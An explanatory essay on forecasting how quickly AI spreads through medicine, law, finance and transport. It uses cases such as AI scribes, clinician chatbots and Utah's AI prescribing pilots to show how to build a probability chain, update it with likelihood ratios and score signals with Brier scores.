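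These cases support only modest conclusions. A demonstration is poor evidence that a system works reliably, and in these cases even reliable systems didn't reach wide use within four years. When a working technology has been held up only by a lack of permission or money, a law or payment that provides it is a good reason to move the expected date earlier, usually to between two and eight years away. That law or payment deserves little weight if the technology doesn't work yet or faces other obstacles.

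The delays may be shorter for AI, because many organisations can get a better model through an update to software they already have. They should shorten first for tasks that need no new equipment, training or approvals.

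## Use that needs no approval

Some AI enters regulated work without a permit, a billing code or a tender. A forecaster who waited for these institutional signals would have missed most of the AI that doctors, patients and litigants now use. For these uses, what a system can do, what it costs and how easily people can start using it may predict adoption better.

OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions, is the clearest example of use that needs no approval. Its monthly US users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. That is an average doubling time of less than three months. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that the core product is free because drug and device companies pay for adverts, and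 that a clinician needs only a provider number to sign up. The company told NBC News that some 650,000 doctors used it and that it handled questions during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026, or about 40 per doctor.

Doctors' survey answers also fit the objection. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of doctors said they used AI to summarise medical research, up from 13% in 2024. A doctor can do that alone on a phone. The share who used AI to document visits, which usually requires a hospital to buy software and connect it to its records, rose only from 21% to 28%.

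### AI note-taking

An AI scribe records a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. A 2016 US law took most administrative software out of device regulation. Scribes have no billing code of their own, yet by June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic's records system had adopted one or were installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). The figure is probably somewhat high, because it counts every hospital in a health system as soon as that health system begins installing a scribe.

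Counts of cases are a better measure. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system where over 7,000 doctors used AI scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters in 14 months. No AI service with its own billing code appears nearly as often in the insurance claims described earlier. But that is only about 25 encounters per doctor per month, perhaps two days' worth of patients.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 doctors in a network of six hospitals that gave them access to an AI scribe at different times. Within a month of getting access, 56% had used it, and nearly all had within 14 months. In this network, the rollout date was therefore an excellent predictor of when use would begin, though the typical doctor started less than a month later. Hospitals seldom publish these dates, so outsiders would struggle to use them for prediction.

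Scribes can also pay for themselves without a billing code. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, point out that higher billing or fewer refused claims could offset the cost. Aslim and colleagues estimate that access to a scribe raised a doctor's monthly output by about 35 of the units Medicare uses to value doctors' work. At Medicare's 2026 rate of about $33.40 per unit, that would be worth roughly $1,170 a month, probably more than a scribe costs. The estimate is shaky, though, because they call it a 21% rise on an average of 226.8 units, and 35 is about 15% of 226.8. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes smaller benefits across several health systems.

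Capability and demand came before wide use. Nuance, a Microsoft company, had sold an AI scribe since 2020, with people correcting its drafts. It put a fully automatic version on general sale in September 2023, 21 months before the count of Epic hospitals. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* attributes the rapid uptake largely to clinicians who wanted relief from paperwork. The hospital data partly support this explanation. After adjustment for other differences, adoption was 73.1% in the hospitals with the heaviest workload per employee and 61.7% in those with the lightest. Adoption differed far more by ownership, at 70.2% in non-profit hospitals and 28.8% in for-profit ones, perhaps because a few chains decide for many hospitals at once.

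Britain has moved more slowly. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14% of 1,003 family doctors used a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to. The fair US comparison is the 28% of individual doctors, since the 62.6% figure counts hospitals. One possible reason for the gap is that NHS England advised in April 2025 that scribes which summarise consultations probably count as medical devices.

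### Questions to general chatbots

In early 2026, 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). In a June poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly. The questions covered different periods, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how much use grew. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* is a better guide to the trend. It reports the biggest increases among people over 45 and first-time users, which suggests that new people were still taking up the habit.

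Most users told KFF that they wanted a quick answer, and some couldn't afford or get an appointment. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves, among other things, and that nearly all find the information helpful, though that doesn't show the answers were right. The first signal was a capable, free product. The cost and scarcity of doctors may help predict where people will use it most.

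No licensed person reviews these answers, but the person who asked decides what to do with them. Forecasters should count them as a separate category, because millions of conversations would far outnumber everything else in a count of autonomous medical care. Legal and financial questions are harder to track because they rarely leave a public trace unless the person goes to court.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

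Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, so a plaintiff can draft a complaint with AI without anyone's approval. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards, and their share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. That share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by 3.0 points a year after it. It did not jump significantly at the release, which fits a tool that people gradually learned about.

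In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise, including household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. It also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector didn't include legal text. Shah and Levy's own check partly answers this, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT, but it could still miss many AI-drafted complaints that people edited. Cohen-Sasson finds that the surge doesn't correspond closely to poorer groups, which makes debt a less convincing explanation. One plaintiff who used AI to draft complaints with his son is an engineering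 manager at Google, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

Filings without a lawyer rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later total. After subtracting false positives, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of complaints that didn't use a court's template show AI-style drafting. If that share held for all filings, and none of those people would otherwise have sued, AI drafting would account for roughly two fifths of the rise. The real figure could be higher, because some people use AI for advice and write the complaint themselves, or lower, because some would have sued anyway.

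Capability on the specific task was a good signal here. The share without a lawyer rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases, where the main task is to tell a clear story, and hardly at all in intellectual property. But using the same signal to forecast court victories would have failed, since courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with AI-style drafting and 53.6% of the others. Courts reacted later still. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database with 52 rulings on improper AI use in February 2026, up from two a year earlier.

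### Tools the employer has not approved

Figures on unapproved use are poor because staff have reasons to hide it. *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 83% of clinicians adopted AI ahead of official policy. Heidi sells an AI scribe, and using a tool before a policy exists is different from breaking one. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of doctors in a November survey by Doximity used AI daily. Doximity, which has its own AI tools for doctors, also said in its announcement of the survey that few doctors had clear rules for using AI.

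Use at banks is even harder to observe. JPMorgan and several other large banks restricted ChatGPT in early 2023, but they don't publish how many staff use it on their own phones. An older case suggests that some employees ignore such bans. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on WhatsApp and other unapproved apps, even though finance is one of the most closely supervised industries.

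An anonymous staff survey can set a minimum estimate of unapproved use. If 60% of a bank's staff say they use AI every week and the bank has bought licences for 25%, at least 35% are using AI the bank didn't buy. Personal use is probably the best early signal. More than three quarters of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey used AI at least weekly outside work, well above the share who used it for any single task in their practice.

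### When review is only a signature

A doctor who signs an AI note may not have read it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims flagged by software in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Such review is nominal, because the person approving each output has no real chance of catching an error.

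AI scribes may be an example of use that needs no approval. Aslim and colleagues found that doctors left 80 to 90% of the AI's text unaltered, and that this share rose with experience. But doctors kept the AI's note in only about 29% of sessions. If they rejected the rest, they were reviewing the notes strictly. However, the 29% may exclude sessions in which doctors copied parts of the note into the record by hand, so neither figure settles whether scribes are used without real approval.

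The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate can mean good software or careless reviewers, so a forecaster also needs an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose an audit finds serious errors in 3% of notes, and a doctor signs 200 in a row without changing anything. The chance that all 200 were free of serious errors is

0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

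or one in 500, so the doctor has almost certainly missed some. In the British survey, 32% of the doctors who used scribes saw errors often or always. A practice there whose doctors never edit a note would deserve suspicion.

Time per case is a second check. A 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. If doctors sign half their notes within 15 seconds of opening them, they aren't reading those notes in full. Long times are weaker evidence, because a doctor may leave a note open while doing something else. The most direct test is to plant known errors in a sample and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do by adding fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

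How to classify nominal review depends on the forecast:

| The forecast concerns | Count nominal review as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who is legally responsible | Usually assistive | A named person approved the output |
| How many cases the system can handle | Autonomous | Reviewers' time no longer limits volume |
| How many errors reach people | Autonomous | Hardly anyone catches them |

The first row has exceptions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. Where data are available, nominal review should be counted separately, using a threshold chosen in advance, such as reviewers catching fewer than half of planted errors.

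### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology," that AI would keep spreading slowly through high-consequence work, however fast the models improved. The uses described above test that prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as the risk of committing a crime. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, since complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. But complex models may also predict such behaviour little better than simple ones. If so, organisations had no strong reason to switch, and the lag is weak evidence about how soon they will adopt AI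 that clearly outperforms what it replaces.

They also argue that systems become reliable through real use, and that this takes longer when errors are serious. Self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, fit this argument. It applies less where a person can easily correct mistakes. In 2020, Nuance could sell a scribe that still needed human correction, but a taxi company whose cars needed similar correction would have had to keep a driver.

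Another premise is that people and organisations change their habits slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They compare AI with electricity and the personal computer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years, are better comparisons. It adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' direct use of models and probably miss the heaviest users.

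Aslim and colleagues' data support both sides. Nearly every doctor adopted the scribe within 14 months, much faster than electricity spread. But doctors averaged only 29 AI notes a month over the whole period, though the number reached nearly 80 after a year of access. The critical reply accepts that institutions adopt slowly but argues that this is no evidence of how far AI will eventually change society. The agreement about slow adoption matters more to a five-year forecast of use than the dispute about eventual change.

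Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case when they argue that benchmarks don't measure professional work. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, and people without lawyers then filed many more lawsuits, but AI-style complaints did no better in court. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, match a different measure to each stage: benchmarks for new methods, studies of how much a product helps its users for applications, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for later changes. Hospitals didn't follow that order with AI scribes, which many bought before the large studies of time savings appeared.

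Their last premise, that regulation keeps AI from spreading quickly where errors are dangerous, has held up worst. Choosing a treatment is highly consequential, yet hundreds of thousands of clinicians now consult a chatbot about it, though no regulator has approved the practice. The prediction has held up much better for autonomous AI. The eye test had barely spread by 2023, and only about 2% of British financial firms surveyed in 2026 had broadly autonomous agents. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports a narrower version of their claim, that AI spreads slowly where it replaces the responsible person but can spread very quickly where it advises them.

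### Permission, payment or signature

To choose indicators, a forecaster can ask whether a use needs anyone's permission, payment or signature.

| What the use needs | Example | Indicators to use |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | A patient asks a free chatbot about a rash | Tests of that exact task, price and ease of sign-up, then polls and usage counts |
| A professional's signature | A doctor looks up a treatment and prescribes it | The same, plus professionals' personal use, professional rules and malpractice terms |
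| An employer's payment | A hospital gives its doctors an AI scribe | Staff demand, budgets, stated plans, rollout dates and links to existing software |
| A regulator's permission or an insurer's payment | A clinic runs an autonomous eye test | Permits, fees and coverage, with capability as a minimum requirement |

Many uses need more than one of these conditions, and the indicators for whichever is hardest to meet deserve the most weight. An AI scribe, for example, needs a hospital to pay for it and a doctor to sign its notes. Doctors have been eager to sign, so adoption depends mainly on whether the hospital buys it.

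A small change in a forecasting question can change the answer. Employers will mainly determine whether most US doctors use an AI scribe by 2028, but regulators, insurers and courts will also influence whether AI notes enter patients' records without a doctor's signature by then. The rapid spread of scribes should raise the probability of unsigned notes only slightly.

Rules can also change after people have started using a product. New York legislators are considering a ban on some uses of generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government. When people can already use a product freely, an institutional signal is most likely a sign that use will fall.

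## Building and updating a forecast from several signals

Software that prescribes medicines without a doctor's review needs a regulator's permission, insurance, money and patients, so a forecaster has to combine several signals into one probability to predict its use. One example is the question of whether AI will issue at least 100,000 new prescriptions in the United States in 2028 without a doctor reviewing each one first. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative judgements, and readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

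### What the question counts

A "new" prescription is for a medicine that the patient doesn't already take on prescription, so renewals don't count. Of Utah's four pilots, only the one for acne prescriptions could add to the total. The three pilots that the state added in October 2026 cover acne prescriptions, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The older pilot, run by Doctronic, covers only renewals.

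A review by any licensed prescriber counts as a doctor's review, even if it lasts two seconds, because outsiders can't see how carefully the prescriber reads. Figures that state regulators publish by the end of 2029 will settle the question. No national body counts AI prescriptions, so the question could resolve "no" just because a state kept its figures private.

The threshold is tiny compared with all US prescriptions but large compared with the pilots' volume. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, from figures Doctronic gave the state, that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Even if new prescriptions had started from that rate of under 800 a year, they would have to grow at least elevenfold in each of the next two years to reach the threshold. By comparison, Waymo's weekly rides grew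 fivefold in the year to April 2025. OpenEvidence's user count grew about 23-fold a year, but it started from a very small base and needed nobody's approval.

Doctronic's completed renewals may not have been autonomous either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing cases seven months after the launch. Doctors must check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy. If the 2,317 requests had fallen evenly into ten groups, no group would have reached 250.

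### A starting probability from similar services

The reference class should contain services that faced the same kind of obstacle. A service is included here if it operated in a US field where it needed permission, acted on real cases largely by itself, and first received permission at least 27 months ago. The cutoff is 27 months because Utah's acne pilot will have had about that long by the end of 2028. A service counts as a success if it handled 100,000 cases in the last 12 of its first 27 months.

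| Service | First permission | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies | FDA approval, May 2013 | No; its maker gave up on it in 2016 |
| The autonomous eye test | FDA authorisation, April 2018 | No |
| Wing's drone deliveries | FAA certificate, April 2019 | No |
| Paid driverless taxis in California | State permit, June 2022 | Yes |

One success in four gives a starting probability of 25%, but this depends a good deal on which systems are included in the class. Sedasys is a borderline member because a medical team set it up and stayed in the room. Excluding it would raise the share to one in three. Adding insulin pumps that adjust the dose by themselves to the original four would raise the share to two in five. But a pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 adjustments a year, so counting each adjustment as a "case"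 would make the threshold meaningless.

With only four cases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. People tend to forget services that failed early, so 25% may be too high. As a rough check, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.1% of 1,499 machine-written forecasting questions resolved "yes". Those questions have little in common with prescribing, but the result suggests that most proposed events don't happen on time.

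The starting number protects against the base rate fallacy, which Schramm describes in *Lecture 8* as weighting specific information too heavily and forgetting the bigger picture. News from Utah is vivid and specific, so it could easily move the forecast too far.

### Four conditions and their probabilities

The next step is to list the conditions that have to be met and give each one a probability. The table shows the forecaster's probability for each condition by itself, and the probability assuming the earlier conditions have already been met.

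| Condition | By itself | If the earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| States with at least 20 million residents in total permit it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Insurers offer cover | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Someone pays enough to keep the services running | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Providers scale up to 100,000 prescriptions in 2028 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The threshold would require one AI prescription for every 200 people in a population of 20 million, or one for every 35 in Utah, which has about 3.5 million residents. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona and that Texas and Wyoming have programmes like Utah's. Utah, Arizona and Wyoming together have about 12 million people, while Texas has over 30 million, so one decision in Texas could determine whether this condition is met.

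States have copied each other's prescribing rules at very different speeds. New Mexico let trained psychologists prescribe in 2002, and only six more states had followed by 2024. Pharmacists began prescribing contraceptives in Oregon in 2016, and about ten states allowed it by the end of 2019. A probability of 0.7 is based on the assumption that AI will spread more like the pharmacists' authority than the psychologists', and it may be too high.

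The permission is also fragile. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract, according to a Stanford summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't strictly allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A new FDA commissioner could change that position without an act of Congress.

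Funding is uncertain. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that patients pay $4 for a renewal and that the acne service starts at $4.99 a month. At $4 each, 100,000 prescriptions would bring in $400,000, which wouldn't pay for many doctors to check samples, so investors, employers or health insurers would probably have to add money. Use could grow quickly if a large online clinic took part. Hims & Hers, for example, had over two million subscribers in 2025, and one new prescription for 5% of them would be enough to reach 100,000.

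Multiplying the first column of probabilities treats the conditions as independent:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18

Multiplying the second uses the correct rule for events that affect one another, in which each probability assumes the earlier events:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

0.7 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.31

The 13-point difference between them comes entirely from the links between the conditions. If Texas permits AI prescribing, its officials will probably have seen results from Utah, and insurers can use the same results to set premiums. Companies with permission and insurance will also find it easier to raise money.

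The two columns have to be consistent with each other. If cover has a 70% chance overall and an 85% chance with permission, its chance without permission, x, must satisfy

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × x = 0.7

so x = 0.35. A forecaster who thinks that insurers would almost never offer cover without permission should lower the overall 70%.

Small changes to the inputs can change the forecast a lot. Lowering all four conditional probabilities by 0.1 reduces the result from 31% to 18%, and raising them by 0.1 increases it to 52%. The gap between 31% and the reference class's 25% is unimportant compared with that range. A result of 2% or 80% would have been a reason to look for a mistake in the chain.

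### The multiple-stage fallacy and the missing step

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%, but Trump won. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his explanation that Silver probably judged the later stages by his existing beliefs about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after Trump survived the earlier ones.

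After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry, splits the market's figure into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. People who have learned to distrust high probabilities may hesitate to write down 90%, even where it is right. In a long chain, underestimating each step makes the final estimate far too low. Ten steps at 95% multiply to 60%, but ten at 80% multiply to 11%.

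Some critics of the idea correctly reply that the multiplication rule is always true. The errors come from wrong inputs and from treating optional steps as necessary. In the prescribing example, the Department of Veterans Affairs could conceivably use AI in its own hospitals without waiting for state permission. If such routes had a 5% chance of producing 100,000 prescriptions when the main route fails, the total probability would rise from 31% to about 35%.

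It can be hard to tell which steps are necessary. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that gave a 7% chance of US respiratory infections halving by 2040, because a chain of requirements would all have to be met. Its first reason was that more than 200 viruses cause colds. That is a serious obstacle for a vaccine but a much smaller one for air cleaning, which doesn't have to target each virus. For each step, a forecaster should ask whether the outcome could happen without it.

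The opposite error is to leave out a necessary step. Pharmacists can refuse to fill a prescription they doubt, but none of the four conditions covers this. Adding a 0.9 probability that pharmacies would accept AI prescriptions once the other conditions were met would lower the forecast from 31% to 28%. The error is larger when the missing step is less likely to be met. Without the payment condition, the forecast would have been 42%. Companies that announce launch dates often make this error because they concentrate on the steps they control.

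### Updating on two events in October

Suppose the forecaster finished the chain on 5 October 2026, when the acne pilot began. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's main health systems, had signed on. On 22 October, the radio station KUER published Doctronic's low refill numbers.

After each event, the forecaster updates the odds using a likelihood ratio, the measure of a signal's strength used earlier for the 20 invented products. There is no past data to calculate the ratio from, so the forecaster has to estimate how probable the event would be if the final answer were "yes" and how probable it would be if the answer were "no".

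| Date | Event | Chance if "yes" | Chance if "no" | Ratio | Odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Oct | Chain completed | | | | 0.45 | 31% |
| 9 Oct | Health systems sign on | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 22 Oct | Low refill numbers | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.34 | 25% |

The health systems get a modest ratio because joining a pilot commits them to little. The refill numbers get a stronger one because they measure cases. That ratio shouldn't be any higher, since most patients can get a renewal from their own doctor's office, while someone with acne may wait weeks for a dermatologist. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the events are independent evidence.

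Forecasters can overreact to loud opposition. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter complaining that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement too late and calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. A forecaster who gave the letter a likelihood ratio of 0.3 would have cut a 31% forecast to 12%. Within six months, however, the state had set up a working group with the board and added three pilots.

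The board could object, but other officials made the decision. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the field to grant an agreement. An objection from that agency's head should therefore shift the forecast much more than the board's letter did.

A long period without an expected event is also evidence, and forecasters who update only when something happens will stay too optimistic. Suppose half of the 70% chance of enough states granting permission falls before the end of 2027. If no large state has acted by then, the remaining probability is 0.35 / 0.65, or 54%, and the probability of the whole chain falls from 31% to 24%. Providers would also have less time to scale up, which would lower it further.

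### Counting one permit twice

Now suppose that Texas permits AI to issue new prescriptions in early 2027. The first condition is met, so its probability rises from 0.7 to 1 and the chain gives

1 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.45

In odds, that is a rise from 0.45 to 0.81, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Applying this ratio to the October forecast raises the odds from 0.34 to 0.60 and the probability from 25% to 38%.

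Changing the condition and then also treating the permit as new evidence, with a ratio of, say, 2, would count the permit twice. The forecast would rise to 55%, which is 17 points too high. The error would be hard to notice because each step looks reasonable on its own.

A permit's terms can affect the forecast, as well as the fact that it was granted. If Texas sets no limit on the number of patients, scaling up becomes easier, so the forecaster should raise the last probability in the chain, perhaps from 0.7 to 0.75. If Texas requires a doctor to review the first 1,000 prescriptions for every drug, the forecaster should lower that probability. Making each change within the chain records which condition the news affected.

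### What expert panels predicted about adoption

A forecaster can check their own chain against a panel's forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, started in June 2025. LEAP asks 339 experts, along with "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments), for dated predictions of both capability and use. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared some early forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

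| Measure | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| US work assisted by generative AI | 4% in 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

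The panel underestimated all four, but by very different amounts. AI passed the FrontierMath forecast about four years early, while use of AI at work was only 1.7 percentage points above the forecast. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Experts' underestimates of capability are therefore a poor reason to double their adoption forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions that 169 people answered in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Carbon capture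 needs factories, customers and subsidies, so its slow growth may be a better guide to robotaxis or medical devices than the benchmark results are.

Individual forecasters in that tournament didn't beat a simple rule that extended the trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. A forecaster working alone should therefore calculate the trend first and ask a few other people for their forecasts before showing them the chain.

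Of the panel's forecasts, the one for ride-hailing is the closest to a forecast of autonomous AI in a regulated sector. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expects 12%. It is too early to score these forecasts, but Waymo's growth allows a rough comparison. Waymo went from about 150,000 rides a week in October 2024 to over 500,000 in November 2026. If the total number of trips stayed level, its share is now about 0.9%. Four more years of growth at the same rate would bring it to 10%, half the experts' median forecast.

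Autonomous-vehicle experts pushed back their expected deployment dates while AI's abilities were exceeding most forecasts. McKinsey's survey *Where to next?* found that they expected large-scale robotaxi service in 2030, a year later than in the previous survey. Their expected dates for most other uses had slipped by one to two years.

Forecasting platforms offer more estimates, but their quality varies. On the play-money market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the middle estimate is just under 10%, compared with 8% from the expert panel, but very few people have traded on it. AI systems are becoming a useful alternative. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, so adding forecasts helps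 only if they are good.

A forecaster who borrows a panel's number should read the exact question behind it. LEAP asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion below *Introducing LEAP* records. A forecaster who had used the original figure in a chain of probabilities would have mistaken a predicted share of panellists for the probability of rapid progress.

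### A watch list for four sectors

The watch list has one or two signals for each sector, chosen because they bear on that sector's binding condition. The last column assumes a forecast that autonomous use will grow substantially by the end of 2028.

| Sector | Likely binding condition | Signal to watch | Public source | How often to check | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
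| Medicine: prescribing | Permission in a large state | Texas or Arizona allows new prescriptions; Utah's pilots move past review of every case | State AI offices and medical regulators | Monthly | Utah lets an agreement lapse, or every pilot is still in its first stage at the end of 2027 |
| Medicine: diagnosis | Fit with small practices, at a price they can bear | Yearly number of autonomous eye tests | Medicare's claims counts and fee rules | Yearly | Two more years of flat numbers |
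| Law | Rules on who may practise | More firms like Garfield AI; software providers in Utah's legal sandbox | Solicitors Regulation Authority; Utah courts | Every three months | Regulators narrow the schemes, or no second firm appears |
| Finance | Banks' own risk controls | Share of firms whose agents act within set rules, and what those agents may do | Bank of England and FCA survey; OCC bulletins; banks' annual reports | Survey every two years, the rest every three months | Broad autonomy is still at about 2% of firms in the next survey |
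| Infrastructure: robotaxis | Permission for new areas and roads | Applications, trips and limits on permits | CPUC and California DMV | Monthly | The freeway bar lasts through 2027, or trips stop growing for two quarters |
| Infrastructure: power grids | The requirement for certified operators | A draft standard that relaxes it | North American Electric Reliability Corporation | Twice a year | No draft by the end of 2027 |

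Robotaxis have the best public data. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a report for Washington DC's transport department, covers crash reports to the federal road safety agency, the DMV's crash reports and the quarterly reports that companies send to the California Public Utilities Commission. There is much less public data on autonomous prescribing. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of AI Policy's page on the state's prescribing pilot, includes reports and said about three months after the launch that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

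The next dated signal for prescribing will come soon, when Utah decides whether to renew, change or end its agreement with Doctronic. Doctronic signed the 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) in January 2026. Utah has just added three pilots, so it will probably renew the first, and a renewal on the same terms would change the forecast very little. A refusal would be a surprise and should change it a lot.

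### Keeping a log and dropping weak signals

A log should record the date, the probability, the news that changed it and the ratio used, all before the answer is known. The October table above would work as a log. Without one, people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. Public logs of famous predictions are a weaker test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success in five settled predictions, but it deliberately collects the most publicized ones, so the 20% is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts.

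A forecast about 2028 can't be checked for two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve within six to 24 months and giving more weight to those who do well. For prescribing, useful short-term questions would be whether Utah renews Doctronic's agreement by March 2027, whether the acne pilot passes 100 patients by June 2027, and whether any state with more than five million residents permits new AI prescriptions by the end of 2027.

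Once the outcome is known, forecasters can test each signal by recalculating the forecast without it and comparing the Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Without the health systems' announcement, the October forecast would have been 19% instead of 25%.

| Final answer | Score with the signal | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| No | 0.06 | 0.03 |

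Lower scores are better, so using the signal would improve the score by 0.10 if the answer is "yes" and worsen it by 0.03 if the answer is "no". Across a group of similar questions, it would improve the average score if more than about 22% of them resolved "yes".

One result can't show whether a signal works, so a forecaster with a short record should first drop the signals that take the most time to follow and have improved the score least. The forecaster might stop following a hospital's press releases if they haven't helped after a year, but a free yearly count of cases is worth keeping longer.
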